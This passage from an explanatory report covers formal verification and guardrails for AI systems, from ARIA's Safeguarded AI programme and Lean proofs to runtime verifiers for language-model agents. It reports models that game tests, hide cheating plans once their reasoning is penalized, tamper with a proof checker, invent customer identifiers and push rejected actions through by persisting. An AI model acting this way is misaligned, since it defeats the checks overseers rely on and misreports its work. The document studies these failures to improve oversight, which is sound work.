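The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is the programme that Ammann now directs, also called Safeguarded AI. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, backs it with £59 million. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act on the world only through a verifying "gatekeeper". In April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were starting work on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses.

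The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then its director, said he had cancelled a plan to fund a team that would develop specialized AI for the purpose. General models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million this freed went into tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications but let the first-round teams finish their projects. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current page, says the original plan assumed that risky AI might not become openly available, which turned out to be wrong. Ammann's plan of May 2026 adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

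The programme now focuses its first applications on cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including code on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents. A further call, described in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds verified security software, with a deadline of 31 October 2026. The programme is due to end in 2027.

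There is good evidence that this narrower aim is achievable. An earlier American programme, HACMS, put formally verified software into real machines, including a helicopter with people on board, and the verified parts withstood sustained attacks by experts. That took a lot of skilled work, which AI might now do. The critics also expected verification to work for software, because a program's environment consists largely of other programs and the messages they send. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't regard it as a substitute for making AI itself safe. ARIA's stated reason for the change is the speed of AI progress, not the critics' arguments. Even so, the programme will now spend less on the harder question of whether anyone can build a trustworthy world model for a physical system with a powerful AI in charge.

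A 2024 bet addresses that question directly. Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against $1,000 from Ben Goldhaber, another author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, that nobody would soon produce a mechanical lock with a proof that it can't be picked. A lock is about as simple as a useful physical device gets. It has a few moving parts, and its world model needs mechanics but no biology or psychology. The model must also define picking in a way that covers tools nobody has invented yet, and onlookers began arguing about that definition before the two had settled the terms. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the people trying to pick the lock can study it first. Hatfield-Dodds wins on 31 December 2026 unless a verified design and at least three working copies exist by then. If they do, experts have until the end of 2027 to open one without the key.

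## Checking a finished result instead of each step

Guarantees about vehicles and locks need a world model because they concern what happens after the verifier decides. Some jobs end in something the verifier can examine completely before it decides, such as a number, a program or a mathematical proof. The verifier doesn't have to follow the steps that led to the result, so the proposer can guess or make many failed attempts. If the specification describes exactly the result people want, acceptance also means that the intended outcome has been achieved, which the rules for single payments could not establish.

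### Answers that are easier to check than to find

In 1876 Édouard Lucas proved that 2^67 − 1 is not a prime number, but his method didn't reveal its factors. Frank Nelson Cole presented them in 1903:

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927

Trying one prime after another would have taken more than ten million divisions. Cole's cleverer method still reportedly took him three years of Sundays, but checking his answer takes one long multiplication. The two factors are a *certificate*, a piece of evidence that makes a claim easy to check, and they would be just as convincing if a language model had guessed them.

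Certificates can also settle famous conjectures. The Jacobian conjecture is, roughly, that a map built from polynomials can be reversed if a certain determinant of the map is a nonzero constant. A counterexample can consist of one map and two points that it sends to the same place. Anyone can check it by computing the determinant and substituting the points into the map. The Week's *The controversy over OpenAI's maths miracle* relays a report that Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, found a counterexample in 2026, after the conjecture had been open for nearly a century.

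A claim that something does not exist can be much harder to certify. Suppose someone wants to color the whole numbers from 1 to *n* red or blue so that no three numbers of the same color satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². A list of 7,824 colors is enough to certify that this is possible for *n* = 7,824. It is impossible for *n* = 7,825, but the computer proof that Heule, Kullmann and Marek produced in 2016 took up about 200 terabytes.

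Even an easy check can test the wrong thing. Suppose a customer with 30 open invoices sends the company a single payment without listing the invoices it covers. There are more than a billion possible sets of invoices. The agent proposes one, and the verifier checks that its amounts add up to the payment. But if the 30 invoices come to $30,000, there are only about three million possible totals in cents, so each total matches more than 350 sets on average. The verifier would accept any of them, although the customer meant only one. Cole's multiplication avoids this problem because any two factors greater than 1 prove that the number isn't prime.

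### Programs that arrive with a proof

Searching for a proof that a program is safe can take a verifier a long time. In *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, the program's author does this work instead and sends the proof with the program. The recipient's software derives a formula called the *verification condition* from the program. This formula is true only if the program obeys the recipient's safety policy. The software then checks that the proof establishes the formula.

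Suppose the invoice agent submits a script to pay suppliers overnight, when nothing else makes payments. The script starts a total at 0 and goes through a list of invoices. It pays an invoice of *a* dollars only if total + *a* ≤ 5,000, and then adds *a* to the total. The author labels the loop with the invariant total ≤ 5,000. The verification condition has two parts:

- 0 ≤ 5,000
- If total ≤ 5,000 and total + *a* ≤ 5,000, then total + *a* ≤ 5,000

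Both are obviously true, so the proof is short. If a fraudster changes the limit in the script to 50,000, the recipient's software derives a different second part, which requires total + *a* ≤ 50,000 to imply total + *a* ≤ 5,000. That implication is false, so no proof of it can pass. The recipient doesn't need to know who wrote the script or whether anyone altered it on the way.

Necula and Lee tried the method on small programs that sort network traffic inside an operating system. Checking each proof took a few milliseconds, and the operating system could then run the program at full speed without monitoring it.

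Proof assistants such as Lean also separate constructing a proof from checking it. In Lean, a mathematical statement is a type, like the types that restrict a payment to positive amounts, and a proof is an expression of that type. People, search programs or language models can construct the expression by any method. A small program called the *kernel* then checks that it has the required type. A bug in a search program can waste time, but it can't make a false theorem pass unless the kernel has a bug too. Independent kernels also exist, so a reader who doubts one can check the same proof with others.

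Readers also need to know what the proof assumes. In Lean, an author can skip a step by writing `sorry`, which marks the result with a warning, or by adding the step as an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. When OpenAI published ten machine-written proofs in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no `sorry` and took this to mean that every step was fully verified, but the absence of `sorry` doesn't rule out added axioms. A better test is the Lean command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one that `sorry` introduces.

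### Sound and fallible checkers

For most programs the usual check is a set of tests, which a wrong program can pass. This matters little when the proposer is usually right but a great deal when it is usually wrong. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones, and the proposer keeps trying until the checker accepts. If *p* is the probability that an attempt is right and *f* the share of wrong answers that pass, the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong is

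*f*(1 − *p*) / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*))

A sound checker that accepts every right answer has *f* = 0, so the proportion is zero, but the proposer needs more attempts.

| Attempts that are right | Accepted answers that are wrong, fallible checker | Average attempts, fallible checker | Average attempts, sound checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 4.6 | 5 |
| 1% | 66% | 34 | 100 |

In the second row, 10,000 attempts contain 100 right answers and 9,900 wrong ones. The fallible checker accepts the 100 right answers and 198 of the wrong ones. It stops sooner than the sound checker only because it often stops at a wrong answer. Allowing more attempts doesn't help, since each new attempt has the same chances. For just 2% of accepted answers to be wrong, the tests would have to pass only about one wrong answer in 5,000.

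If the checker is imperfect and tasks vary in difficulty, retrying increases the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the proposer gets 50% of attempts right on the easy ones and 1% on the hard ones. After one attempt at each task, about 6% of the accepted answers are wrong. The proposer then retries only the tasks whose answers the checker rejected, which are mostly hard. By the time the checker has accepted an answer for every task, 34% of the answers are wrong.

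In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let language models attempt small programming tasks until a program passed the ordinary tests, then ran a larger set of hidden tests on it. One program, meant to pick the positive numbers from a list, turned decimals into whole numbers. The ordinary tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers. Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. As a result, some weak models given unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model.

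Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts were worthwhile if computing cost nothing but a wrong program did harm. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. When the harm was great enough, the best number for some models was zero. These models are old, and current ones would solve most of the tasks on the first attempt, but the formula applies equally to a strong model on problems it rarely solves.

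A sound checker doesn't guarantee that the proposer will ever succeed. If the proposer can't solve a problem, the checker rejects every attempt, and somebody has to decide when to stop generating more.

### Training a model to pass

The 2% in the example is an average over the wrong answers a model gives, and training can change which wrong answers those are. Developers often reward a model during training whenever its program passes the tests, which encourages wrong programs that pass as much as right ones. The share of wrong programs that pass can therefore rise well above 2% even if the tests stay the same.

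In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that learned, while training on programming tasks, to pass tests without writing the code they were meant to check. A second model could often detect the cheating by reading the first model's written reasoning. When the researchers penalized the first model for reasoning that revealed plans to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning those plans.

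A proof checker gives the model less to exploit, provided the model can't interfere with the checker. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean task in which an agent earned full marks for an invalid proof because its submission could change how the checker ran. The kernel's logic was sound, but the task setup let the agent control part of the trusted base. Reviewers examined 456 runs and found that the agent had cheated at least once in 69% of them. This is not an estimate of how often agents cheat, because the researchers selected these runs from more than 31,000 and included some that testers had set up to provoke cheating.

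### Programs with machine-checked proofs

Language models can now write a program together with a proof that it meets its specification for every input. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 formal specifications and had off-the-shelf models write programs and proofs for them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verification tool for Rust), and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so the figures alone don't show which language is easiest. But Dafny and Verus use solvers that fill in many proof steps automatically, while a Lean author usually has to supply more of them.

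Bursuc and colleagues reported that models' best success rate on a related task, completing the proofs of existing Dafny programs, rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. The remaining failures do little harm because the checker rejects them and the model can try again.

A bad specification is more dangerous because the checker can't reject it. Suppose the company wants a program that sorts its unpaid invoices by due date, and the specification requires only that each invoice in the output is due no later than the next. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the proof is valid for every input even though the program drops every invoice. The specification also has to require that the output contains the same invoices as the input, each the same number of times.

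Models make these mistakes too when they write the specifications themselves. VERINA, a 2025 benchmark by Ye and colleagues, separately scores the code, specifications and proofs that a model writes in Lean. Only about half of the best model's specifications were both strict enough to exclude wrong outputs and loose enough to allow every right one. That model proved fewer than one program in 20 correct on its first attempt. Models have since become much better at writing proofs, but a better prover is also more likely to produce a valid proof that a program meets a weak specification.

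### OpenAI's mathematics in 2026

Research mathematics depends even more on checking, because few people can judge a new proof. In February 2026, after trying an internal model on ten research problems, OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By August, it had partly addressed this problem by having a model translate its own arguments into Lean. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results that an early version of OpenAI's Astra model produced and translated in this way. Finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices of OpenAI's existing Sol model.

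On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that they came from a test of about 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean. A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims.

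Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he worries most about the results without Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

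The number of failures matters when a checker can make mistakes. Suppose the model had solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and written wrong proofs for the rest. If reviewers had passed every right proof and 2% of the wrong ones, OpenAI would have released 374 results, and 74 of them, about one in five, would be wrong. These figures are invented, and the real error rate may be much lower. But careful review doesn't ensure a low error rate, and outsiders can't estimate the rate without knowing how often the model was wrong. If OpenAI had released only the results with Lean proofs, as the mathematician Alex Townsend thinks it should have done at first, the number of failures would hardly matter.

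People also need access to a certificate before they can check it. OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, a famous question about the mathematics behind particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Other mathematicians can't check the proof until the committee releases it.

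### Whether the theorem is the intended one

When a proof passes, the kernel has confirmed the formal statement. Someone still has to read that statement and decide whether it is the intended one, which takes much less work than reading the proof but can be harder than it looks. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 with natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A formula copied symbol by symbol from a textbook can therefore mean something different and be easier to prove.

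Errors in formal statements can persist for years in material that experts use. In 2025 Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh re-examined miniF2F, a standard collection of competition problems in English and Lean. According to earlier papers, the best systems translated 97% of such problems correctly and proved 69%, so combining them should have solved about 67%. The combination solved only 36% when the researchers required each proof to match the English problem. Much of the shortfall arose because the English and Lean versions disagreed in more than half the problems. After the researchers corrected the collection, the best result rose to 70%.

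A faithful statement can still come with an unfaithful proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It published a 166-page paper and a Lean proof, and described the Lean files as formalizations of the paper's results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found places where they differ. One lemma in the paper bounds the solution *N*⁻¹*F* of an equation in terms of its input *F*. Write ‖*G*‖ₖ for the largest value that *G* or any of its derivatives up to order *k* can take, ignoring signs. The two versions are:

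- Paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C*ₘ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K*ₘ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

Here *C*ₘ and *K*ₘ are constants that do not depend on *F*. The Lean version is weaker because it needs one more derivative of *F*. If the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* are small but the next is very large, the Lean bound barely constrains the solution. Elsewhere, both the inequality and the argument for it are different.

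Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean check therefore supports the theorem, but it doesn't show that the argument in the paper is correct.

The mismatch results from how models produce such proofs. A model receives a formal theorem and a written proof, then revises its Lean version of the proof until Lean accepts it. No step compares the accepted proof with the written one. If the written proof contains an error, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

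Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra an invalid proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked the model to write the proof in Lean, it used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the Lean proof had passed might conclude that the original proof was right.

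OpenAI could make the specification stricter by requiring a Lean version of every numbered lemma in the paper and requiring the final proof to use them. The kernel would then check many intermediate claims, but people would have to compare each one with its English version. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no computer program can make this comparison for every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities is in general harder than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a universal method, but not comparing a single lemma with its translation. Astra itself reported the weaker bound in less than four minutes when they asked it to look for discrepancies in that lemma.

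Axiom Math, which develops a rival prover, aims to publish a readable proof alongside each Lean proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that some of the company's work has passed peer review. Referees can judge whether a result is new and whether its explanation makes sense, which the kernel can't do.

Mathematicians hoped a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem would provide new methods for understanding turbulence and other complicated flows, as well as a yes or no answer. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), they believe OpenAI's proof is correct but have learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, thinks the paper could still advance the field after "some serious re-writing".

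## Whether refusing bad steps leads to a good outcome

Rejecting a proof wastes only computing time, but the company may well owe Harlow the $600 that the invoice verifier blocked. Whether Harlow gets paid depends on what the system does next.

### What can follow a refusal

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a language for writing rules about agents. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, if the recipient is not a family member, the agent has to ask the user. A rule's author can choose among four responses:

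- *Retry.* The system tells the model which rule it broke, and the model proposes something else.
- *Substitute.* The system carries out an action that the author chose in advance, such as slowing a car down.
- *Ask.* A person decides whether the action goes ahead.
- *Stop.* The task ends.

With $4,600 already paid today, a retry can't get Harlow's $600 bill paid, because the policy requires payment of the exact amount and another $600 would exceed the cap. The agent could still use the retry to pay a different $300 bill, whereas stopping would leave that one unpaid too. A substitute action could queue Harlow's bill for tomorrow morning.

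The system could also ask a manager to approve the extra $200. The theorem would then be that the total never exceeds $5,000 without a manager's approval. The verifier has to receive that approval from the company's own system, not through the agent.

### Measuring safe success

A verifier that refuses everything never breaks a rule that only forbids actions, so counting violations is not enough. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, use three measures that take completed tasks into account. For task *i*, let *Rᵢ* be 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, and let *Vᵢ* be 1 if it breaks at least one rule on the way. For *n* tasks:

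- The success rate is the sum of all *Rᵢ*, divided by *n*.
- The safe success rate is the sum of all *Rᵢ*(1 − *Vᵢ*), divided by *n*.
- The unsafe success rate is the difference between them.

Suppose an agent without a verifier completes 70 of 100 tasks, 20 of them by breaking a rule. Its success rate is 70% and its safe success rate is 50%. If a verifier turns all 20 unsafe successes into failures, the success rate falls to 50%, although the company loses only results it didn't want. If the agent instead finds a permitted way to complete 15 of those 20 tasks, both rates are 65%. The success rate falls in both cases, and only the safe success rate shows that the second system is more useful than the agent without a verifier.

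A benchmark with many tasks in which the agent must refuse a request would also make an overly strict verifier look good, unless results for those tasks were reported separately. A verifier that blocked every change would leave the database in the right state on those tasks. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes τ²-bench, a newer version of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, as a mixture of refusal tasks and tasks in which the agent must change the database correctly.

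### The Verifier Tax study

Sah and colleagues tested whether a verifier raises safe success on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. They used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, with a third language model playing the customer. In the simplest of three designs, the agent's tool calls ran immediately. The second design added a planning step and a verifier with only general instructions, and the third also gave the verifier the benchmark's policy rules. They ran every task three times with each model and design, for a total of 2,970 episodes.

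In the table, each cell gives the share of tasks completed, followed by the share completed safely.

| Model and tasks | No verifier | General verifier | Verifier with policy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7%, 0.0% | 25.3%, 0.7% | 23.3%, 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2%, 0.0% | 20.0%, 0.0% | 21.5%, 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7%, 0.7% | 26.0%, 5.3% | 25.3%, 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9%, 2.6% | 5.5%, 4.4% | 5.5%, 2.9% |

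Even with no verifier, agents in the study completed only 0% to 2.6% of tasks both safely and correctly, so refusals didn't cause the low rates of safe success. With GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, adding a planner and a verifier raised the rate from 0.7% to about 5%. In their summary of the study, Dantas and colleagues write that blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because agents found other unsafe routes. They add that the finding rests on this one study and needs replication.

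The paper's introduction and conclusion apply the 94% to episodes, but its results section defines it as the probability that the verifier stops a non-compliant proposal. The results section must be right, because at most half of the episodes can have included an intervention. The figure is for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, where the two designs with a verifier recorded 345 interventions in 690 episodes.

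Even as a share of proposals, 94% is hard to reconcile with the violations that Sah and colleagues found with an audit program. Across all three designs, 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes contained invented or untraceable identifiers. In one episode without a verifier, a customer declined to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test system gave it access to an account. If the verifiers had stopped 94% of calls with invented or untraceable identifiers, far fewer episodes would have contained one. The verifiers probably approved most of these calls, because their printed instructions are to approve any tool that searches for a customer.

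The audit may also have been too strict. Its definition covers any identifier that the agent did not retrieve from the database, which taken literally includes a booking number that the customer typed. In one airline run in the paper, GPT-OSS-20B planned a refund that the policy ruled out. The verifier with policy rules rejected it, and the agent explained the rule and passed the customer to a human. Sah and colleagues present this as a safe recovery, but they report a safe success rate of 0.0% for that model and verifier on airline tasks. Unless the run was not among the counted episodes, the audit marked it as unsafe.

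### Recovery and cost

Sah and colleagues report that agents rarely recovered after a refusal. Among episodes with at least one intervention, the share that still ended in success ranged from about 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks to near 0% on retail tasks. The near-zero figure is based on three safety rejections, none of which led to success.

A recovery rate should also be compared with the success rate in episodes without a refusal. Across both models, agents succeeded almost as often in episodes with a refusal but no tool error (18.7%) as in episodes with neither (21.3%), although easier tasks may also have caused fewer refusals. The success rate fell to 7.7% in episodes with both a refusal and a tool error, such as a badly formed call.

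The study does not test sound deterministic enforcement, for two reasons. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions. And if it rejected three proposals in one turn, the system carried out the last one anyway. This override removes any guarantee of soundness, because an agent can get a rejected proposal carried out by persisting. The override had little effect on the results, since it happened in only 28 episodes and only one of those succeeded.

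The "tax" in the title is the extra tokens used for checking. The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the agent alone. For GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, the average rose from about 32,500 tokens per episode to 90,100 with the policy verifier. Most of the increase came from additional language-model calls rather than from refusals. The verifier issued little more than one rejection per episode on average, while each episode needed 11 to 14 more calls to the model. A verifier that is an ordinary program uses no tokens, so only the retries would add to the total.

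Such a program could also stop the search for John Doe by requiring every name, postcode and order number in a tool call to appear in the customer's messages or an earlier database result. Sah and colleagues propose a similar check that accepts identifiers only from earlier tool results. Taken literally, their rule would refuse the first lookup in every conversation, because there would be no earlier result.

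### Steering the agent to a permitted step

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested deterministic rules on the same airline and retail tasks. Their system, Agent-C, keeps a record *τ* of all tool calls so far. When the model proposes a call *t*, the solver Z3 checks whether the rules *Ψ* can still hold:

there is a continuation *β* such that *τtβ* satisfies *Ψ*

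In one retail task, a customer, Sofia Li, wants to return a camera and gives her order number. An agent under DynaGuard, a guardrail that uses a language model as judge, immediately looked up the order and disclosed its details without checking who she was. Agent-C requires an earlier call to have identified the customer as the order's owner before such a lookup. Later calls can't repair a premature lookup, so Agent-C discards it and the model generates another call. Once the model has identified Li, Agent-C allows the original lookup.

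With open models, Agent-C can discard just the faulty part of a call and let the model continue from there. This requires the model's token probabilities, so Agent-C has to prompt closed models again from the start. Agent-C never carries out a refused proposal. If the retries run out, it issues a harmless call that records an error.

Kamath and colleagues count a task toward utility only if the agent completed it and followed the policy, so utility here is a safe success rate. They also ran the older AgentSpec with the same policies.

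| Model and tasks | No guardrail | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 11.3% | 7.2% | 29.4% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 25.5% | 9.6% | 37.4% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 17.3% | 17.0% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5, retail | 71.0% | Not tested | Not tested | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 38.0% | Not tested | Not tested | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 76.5% | Not tested | Not tested | 80.5% |
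| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0% | Not tested | Not tested | 43.5% |

Deterministic rules greatly increased safe success for the small models. DynaGuard, which uses a language model as judge, reduced it on retail tasks. With Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard raised the share of runs that followed the policy from 37.7% to 77.1% but cut safe success by more than half.

Most of Agent-C's benefit came from checking and retrying rather than from editing calls as the model writes them. For Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, safe success rose from 11.3% to 36.5% when Agent-C could only prompt the model again, and to 42.1% when it could also discard part of a call.

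The gains for the stronger models are less certain. The paper's abstract reports that GPT-5's conformance rose from 83.7% to 100% and its utility from 66.1% to 70.6%. These utility figures don't match the average of the results for the two domains, which rises from 61.0% to 64.3% when weighted by the number of tasks. GPT-5's gain on retail tasks and Claude's on airline tasks are also about as large as the variation between repeated trials. The evidence that sound enforcement did not reduce safe success is stronger than the evidence that enforcement increased it.

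Without a guardrail, GPT-5 broke a rule in 28.7% of airline runs. Agent-C removed all of these violations, but safe success rose by only 4.8 percentage points. So about five in six of the runs that had broken a rule now complied but still didn't complete the task.

Agent-C's 100% conformance follows from its soundness theorem, but covers only the formal rules. Some of these rules require the customer's consent, which Agent-C takes from a tool called `action_confirmed`. Unlike an agent under LEANGUARD, the agent could record consent that the customer never gave, because it calls this tool itself.

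### The same refusal with different responses

Comparisons between Agent-C and other systems don't separate the effect of the rules' quality from the effect of the response to a refusal. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) kept the rules the same and changed only the response. In VeriGuard, a language model writes a policy as a short Python program, and the verification tool Nagini proves that the program meets its formal conditions. Enforcement is only partly deterministic, because another language model reads what the agent is doing and fills in the program's inputs. If that model misreads an account number, the proved program will check the wrong account.

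They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to run a benchmark of attacks on agents. Many of the attacks insert harmful instructions into an ordinary task.

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the whole action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and let the agent replan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
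| Explain the violation and block the call | 0% | 63.3% |

The difference between 0% and 63.3% comes entirely from what happened after the refusal. It was greatest when the attacker's instruction was in the agent's own prompt. In that case, the agent completed 0.5% of its tasks when the action was only blocked, and 50.5% when it was also given an explanation. An explanation alone doesn't enforce anything, because the agent can ignore it, as the 11.9% result shows.

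Explaining refusals and allowing retries is safe only if the verifier is sound. If it is unsound, each retry is another chance for a bad step to pass, just as repeated attempts can get a faulty program past imperfect tests. An explanation can increase this risk by showing an attacker what to change.

### Why the results differ

Neither the type of task nor the size of the models can explain the gap between Agent-C and *The Verifier Tax*. Both studies used the same 165 tasks. With Agent-C, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 42% safe success on retail tasks, while the larger GPT-OSS-20B never exceeded 0.6% in *The Verifier Tax*.

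Part of the gap comes from how the studies define a violation. Even without a guardrail, the small Qwen model had a safe success rate of 11.3% on retail tasks, compared with 0.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, where the audit counted untraceable identifiers as violations. The simulated customers also differed, since Kamath and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for this role and Sah and colleagues used a much smaller model. Comparing rates within each study is therefore more reliable than comparing them across studies.

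Benchmarks are of little help in measuring how often a system completes tasks without violations. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a study of deterministic rules, uses three benchmarks that score task completion. Only one of them, CAR-bench, also measures violations, and it relies partly on a language model to judge them. Researchers who want to measure this rate usually have to build their own audit, which has its own errors.

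The outcome also depends on whether a permitted route to the goal exists. Li's lookup becomes acceptable after one more call, so refusing it barely delays the task. In the attacks used to test VeriGuard, the harmful action is not part of the user's task, so the agent can drop it and continue. But another τ-bench customer, Mia Garcia, asks for a refund to her PayPal account, and no retry can get her one because the policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Under Agent-C, the agent refused and transferred her to a human. This counts as a success only because the benchmark's designers decided that she should not get the refund she asked for.

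An agent's ability to find an acceptable alternative after a refusal matters more in long tasks, because errors compound. Suppose a verifier wrongly refuses 1% of harmless steps. If every refusal ends the task and the errors are independent, only 61% of 50-step tasks finish. If the agent finds an acceptable alternative after nine in ten refusals, 95% finish with the same verifier.

Wang and colleagues measured this kind of loss for a simulated household robot. One of their rules lets the robot pour water only onto objects listed as safe to wet. With such rules in place, the robot carried out none of the hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, but its success rate on harmless instructions fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A harmless instruction could fail because somebody forgot to list a watering can or a bucket.

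### When refusing does harm

A robot that stops does no damage in these household tests, but a car that stops can. Wang and colleagues also tested their rules on driving software, and in two of the scenarios the violation was that the car had stopped, once in the fast lane behind an obstacle and once behind a parked vehicle. Their driving rules therefore change the plan instead of canceling it. For example, when a vehicle ahead is less than 10 m away, a rule sets new distances for following, yielding and overtaking. Wang and colleagues report that the cars complied with the law in every test.

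Medical treatment can leave even less time. Suppose an agent sets the dose on an insulin pump, and the verifier refuses any dose when the latest blood sugar reading is missing. If the sensor fails, the patient gets no insulin, which is soon dangerous for someone whose body makes none. A safer default would be to sound an alarm and deliver insulin at a low, fixed rate that a doctor chose in advance. That rate has to keep the patient safe until someone responds, so the doctor needs to know how quickly the nurses usually come.

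The cost of a wrongful refusal can also differ between two payments of the same size. Suppose the verifier has some reason to doubt an invoice for $1,150, and the probability that it is false is *q*. Paying a false invoice loses $1,150, and withholding a genuine one costs *c* dollars. If nobody is available to ask, refusing has the lower expected cost when

*q* > *c* / (*c* + 1,150)

If refusing costs only a $60 late fee, the company should refuse when *q* is above 5%. If the invoice is for electricity that keeps $20,000 of food frozen, and the supplier is about to cut it off, the company should pay unless *q* is above 95%. When *q* is between 5% and 95%, a single default for doubtful invoices would be wrong in one of these two cases.

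Asking a person avoids this choice if the answer comes in time. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the rules flagged 333 agent-written programs, and the researchers examined the code and approved 58 that an automatic stop would have blocked. But the researchers studied each program carefully, which a busy employee may not do. If false refusals are as common as Tether's, a large company would have many harmless runs to review every day, and reviewers who approve nearly everything may stop reading.

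A refusal that needs a person's review also needs a deadline. If the verifier holds a payroll run on Wednesday because one bank account looks unfamiliar, and the manager is away until Monday, the staff won't be paid on Friday. The company could have the system hold only the doubtful payment, pay everyone else at once, and ask a second manager on Thursday. Someone has to write and test a rule for each of these steps before the agent starts work.

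Refusals can do the most harm halfway through a task. Suppose an airline's agent cancels a passenger's flight and then proposes a new booking, which the verifier refuses because the fare is above a limit. Every accepted step obeyed the rules, but the passenger has no flight. Agent-C has a type of rule that can require a new booking after every cancellation. Its solver would still permit the cancellation, because a booking could still follow and the solver has no information about later fares or free seats. If the agent then tried to finish without a booking, Agent-C would mark the run as ending in error, but the old seat might already be gone.

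The airline could instead give the agent a single rebooking action that secures the new seat before it releases the old one. If the verifier refused that action, the passenger would still have the original flight.
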